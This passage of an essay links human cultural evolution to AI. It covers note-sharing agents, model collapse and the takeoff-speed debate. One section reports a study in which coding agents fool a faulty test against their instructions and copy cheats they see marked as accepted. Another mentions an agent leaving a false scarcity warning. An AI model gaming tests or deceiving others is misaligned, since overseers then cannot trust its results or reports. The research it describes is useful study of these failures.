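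The AI judge gave most of the notes zero for novelty, and only about one in 500 got a high score. Even a high score could mean little, since "Hello, I'm alive!" got full marks for being among the first. The notes also didn't seem to help the agents survive. Populations lasted an average of 1,671 time steps when agents could read the notes and 2,251 when they could not, perhaps because the notes gave them more to process. There were only five runs of each version, so the difference may be chance. The Polar Inuit grew in number once they had the kayak and the bow again, but there is no sign that the population in TerraLingua became more capable as its notes accumulated.

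### What gets lost in copying

Writing and reading notes did not change the models that ran these agents. Developers also train new models on text that older models have written, and this copying does affect the model itself. Earlier researchers found that repeating this makes unusual content disappear and the text more uniform, which they call model collapse.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compare training language models on text from earlier models to passing a language down a chain of human learners. They had small, old models write 50,000 passages, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these and had it write the next 50,000. They repeated this for ten generations. The rarest quarter of sentence types kept only 32% of its diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Sentences such as "It was Anna who broke the window" were among the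 first to disappear. By the third generation "wrung" had turned into "wringed", but "went" mostly lasted through the tenth.

Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The original text scored 0.41. The score after ten generations depended on which passages they used for training:

| Passages kept in each generation | Score after ten generations |
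|---|---|
| All | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.33 |
| The 70% that conveyed information best, as judged by a larger model | 0.48 |

Discarding text at random had almost no effect, while discarding the worst text kept the score above its starting point. Henrich's model of skills also depends on selecting good examples. Irregular verbs still became rarer despite the selection, but developers can also keep the older human text in the training data, which other researchers have found to prevent collapse. Models can therefore learn usefully from other models if a person or program selects what they learn, as the proof checker did for AlphaProof.

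### A cheat that spreads

Communication can also spread things that are false or forbidden. In TerraLingua, one agent tried to keep the south to itself by leaving a false warning that food was scarce there.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads the way useful skills do. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. Only a program written to fool the test could pass it, and the instructions forbade this. Of the agents that worked alone, using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could look at a record of their teammates' programs. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

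Agents may have taken the label as permission, or they may have learned from the cheat how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. Both explanations probably matter. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label made a difference, but most agents still copied.

Cheating did not always spread. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. In teams with one cheater whose program had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after a teammate posted a warning, and two after a second warning. A warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% compared with 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the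 first agent's notes.

The agents that cheated noticed what had worked for others and wrote their own versions of it, which would have been a useful way to learn if the test had been sound. A faulty verifier does more harm when agents communicate, because once one agent fools it, many others can learn how.

Evans and colleagues suggest controlling large groups of agents the way societies control people, through institutions with separate roles such as judge and auditor. Vaid tried something like this on a small scale by adding an AI reviewer. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Removing rejected programs from the record might be better, though the agents would then lose the chance to learn from honest failures.

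### Sharing without words

Agents that write to each other are using a slow, human method. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has pointed out that identical networks have a much faster one. Suppose two copies of a network have the same weights, *w*, and read different books. Training calculates an adjustment to every weight, *g*₁ for the first copy and *g*₂ for the second. If both copies then change their weights to

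*w* − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂)/2

where η sets the size of the step, they remain identical and each has learned from both books. Thousands of copies can do the same. Developers already train large models in much this way, by dividing the text among many computer chips.

People cannot do this, because no two brains are wired alike. A teacher has to turn what she knows into sentences, and the pupil has to reconstruct it. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. One adjustment to a network with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, is 1.6 trillion bits, as much information as 16 billion sentences. Saying that many sentences, at one every three seconds, would take about 1,500 years.

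That comparison exaggerates the advantage. Reading a page may change billions of weights slightly, but those changes together cannot contain more new information than the page did. The real advantage is that the copies do not have to put what they have learned into words, which could matter a great deal for tacit knowledge. For example, a robot that had learned to break flint could pass its skill directly to other robots with the same network and the same kind of arm.

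This kind of sharing works only between networks with the same design and nearly the same weights. Networks trained separately usually store the same skill in different weights, so averaging their weights tends to ruin the skill. Claude and GPT therefore cannot combine their skills this way, although one can learn from the other's text. A model's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, so agents still rely on written messages as they work.

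The method could also reduce variety. Identical networks tend to produce and overlook the same ideas, so they may settle too early on a fairly good solution, as the fully connected groups did in the virtual medicine experiment. Henrich's worry that machines would lack useful copying errors applies most strongly to networks that copy each other perfectly.

### What the step from apes to humans predicts

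Long before anyone ran large teams of AI agents, forecasters were arguing about whether human evolution suggests that AI could progress suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, thinks it does. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same design, yet humans have been to the moon. If a modest change in brains made that possible, he argues, a modest change in AI systems could produce a similar jump, perhaps before anyone was ready for it.

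Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagrees in a reply quoted in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for doing science or accumulating culture, and that an animal gained little from passing on its knowledge. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers, however, are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, and usefulness should improve fairly steadily. Steady progress can still be very fast, and Ngo notes that Christiano expects it to be much faster than most people do.

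Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* offers a more specific explanation of the jump in human abilities. Most animals' learning is almost entirely lost when they die, but culture lets humans pass some of theirs on. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.26 billion over a generation of 20 years. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of that, it passes on the equivalent of 126,000 adjustments per generation, while natural selection makes one. Pope argues that AI training has no waste on this scale, so developers cannot get a similar jump by eliminating it.

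The numbers are very rough, because they are based on equating a small change in one brain with the effect of natural selection on a whole population. But the explanation doesn't depend on the exact ratio. As long as individuals learn far faster than species evolve, keeping even a little of what they learn makes a big difference.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis leads to a related argument about the pace of progress. Chimpanzees had little culture to learn, so better cultural learning would have brought them few benefits, and without better learning their culture could not grow. A species that escaped this trap would seem to improve very suddenly. Language models were never in the trap, because their developers could give them a huge amount of human text from the beginning. Their abilities should therefore grow gradually as they get better at using roughly the same text. This argument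 is more convincing for models that learn only from human text than for those that wrote the proofs of 2026, which can now add to what there is to learn.

Ngo doubts that the cultural explanation favours gradual progress. Perhaps animals have so little culture because it is not very useful until they can copy accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the chain breaks on average at the tenth learner. At 95% it breaks at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore sharply increase what culture can do. Henrich's model has a similar threshold. AI agents could have one too, for example in how reliably they build on each other's results. Ngo puts the chance that this is the most important reason animals lack culture at 40%, and the chance that Christiano's explanation is at 45%, but stresses that these are very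 rough guesses.

Ngo also thinks developers could overlook something simple and powerful, as natural selection did. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. If companies discover an overlooked idea only once they have much more computing power, its effect could be larger and more sudden. A reader of Ngo's post replied that even clumsy developers would progress fairly smoothly if they kept measuring usefulness, because the goal matters more than their skill in pursuing it.

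The jump in scores on Chollet's puzzles in 2024 shows that a new training method can produce a sudden gain on a particular test. But Christiano's claim is about usefulness in general, which could have increased more smoothly over the same period. Ngo concludes that Christiano's argument is plausible but far from fully convincing, and that the exercise made very fast progress seem only slightly more likely.

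### Could sharing bring the jump back?

Pope's argument depends on AI losing nothing like the knowledge that animals lose when they die, but today's agents lose most of what they find out during a task unless they keep notes. If models could keep learning while people used them, and pooled what they learned as Hinton describes, a discovery by one copy could quickly reach them all.

The size of this jump depends on how much of what each copy learns is new to the others. Suppose a model could discover 100,000 useful tricks, and a million copies each find one at random every day. A copy working alone would need at least 270 years to find them all. If the copies share, they will find all but about five on the first day. After that they have almost nothing left to share, and progress slows to the rate at which new tricks come within reach. Rapid progress would continue only if each discovery made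 others possible, as advocates of the collective brain say happens among people. A bad trick would spread just as fast, and would be much harder for a reviewer to spot in billions of weights than in a shared record.

Pope accepts that AI progress could still accelerate sharply, either because AI systems help to improve AI or because they seek out their own training data. He expects both processes to be less abrupt than the human jump, since neither would suddenly make learning many times faster. Sharing what agents learn between copies might have that effect if they now lose most of it, but nobody has measured how much would be worth keeping.

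*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich's work, argues that even a very intelligent machine would be held back by the supply of evidence. It asks whether the reader would rather have an IQ of 200 or all the research papers of the next 50 years. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game go by playing against itself, overtook centuries of human experience in days, but only because it could produce as many games as it needed. In most other areas, evidence can't be produced so quickly. The essay overstates how similar humans and chimpanzees are when it says they differ little or not at all in individual intelligence, because Herrmann and colleagues found equal scores only on physical tasks and only in toddlers. Mathematics has also turned out to be more like go than the essay suggests, because software can check proofs automatically.

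In other fields, the time it takes to gather evidence still limits progress. A million copies of an AI system could share the result of a medical trial within seconds, but they would all have to wait to see whether the patients got better. A sudden jump is therefore more plausible in mathematics and software than in medicine. AI research is in between, because small networks are quick to test but full-sized ones are not.
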